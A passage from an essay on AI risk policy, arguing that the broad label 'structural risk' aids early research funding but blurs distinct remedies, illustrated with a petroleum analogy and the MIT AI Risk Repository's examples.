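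A broad term helps with that kind of search because researchers do not yet know which mechanism will matter. It also covers harms that involve several mechanisms at once, such as gradual disempowerment. A funder that supported only work on payoffs, or only work on market structure, might not fund a project on such a harm.

The petroleum example supports the broad term less well once the harms are known. Governments reduced air pollution by banning leaded gasoline and requiring cleaner engines, and each country could do this on its own. Climate change requires many countries to act, and each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Neither remedy does much about an oil state that invades its neighbor. Calling all three harms structural would not have helped anyone choose between engine standards, a treaty and military force.

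The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the expert survey, refers to "structural dynamics" but gives examples: competition between companies or countries, the replacement of human labor, and market concentration. It then suggests competition policy, labor protections and governance arrangements. The examples are specific enough for a reader to see that a law to protect workers would not break up a monopoly, but "competition between companies or countries" still groups together two races that need different remedies.
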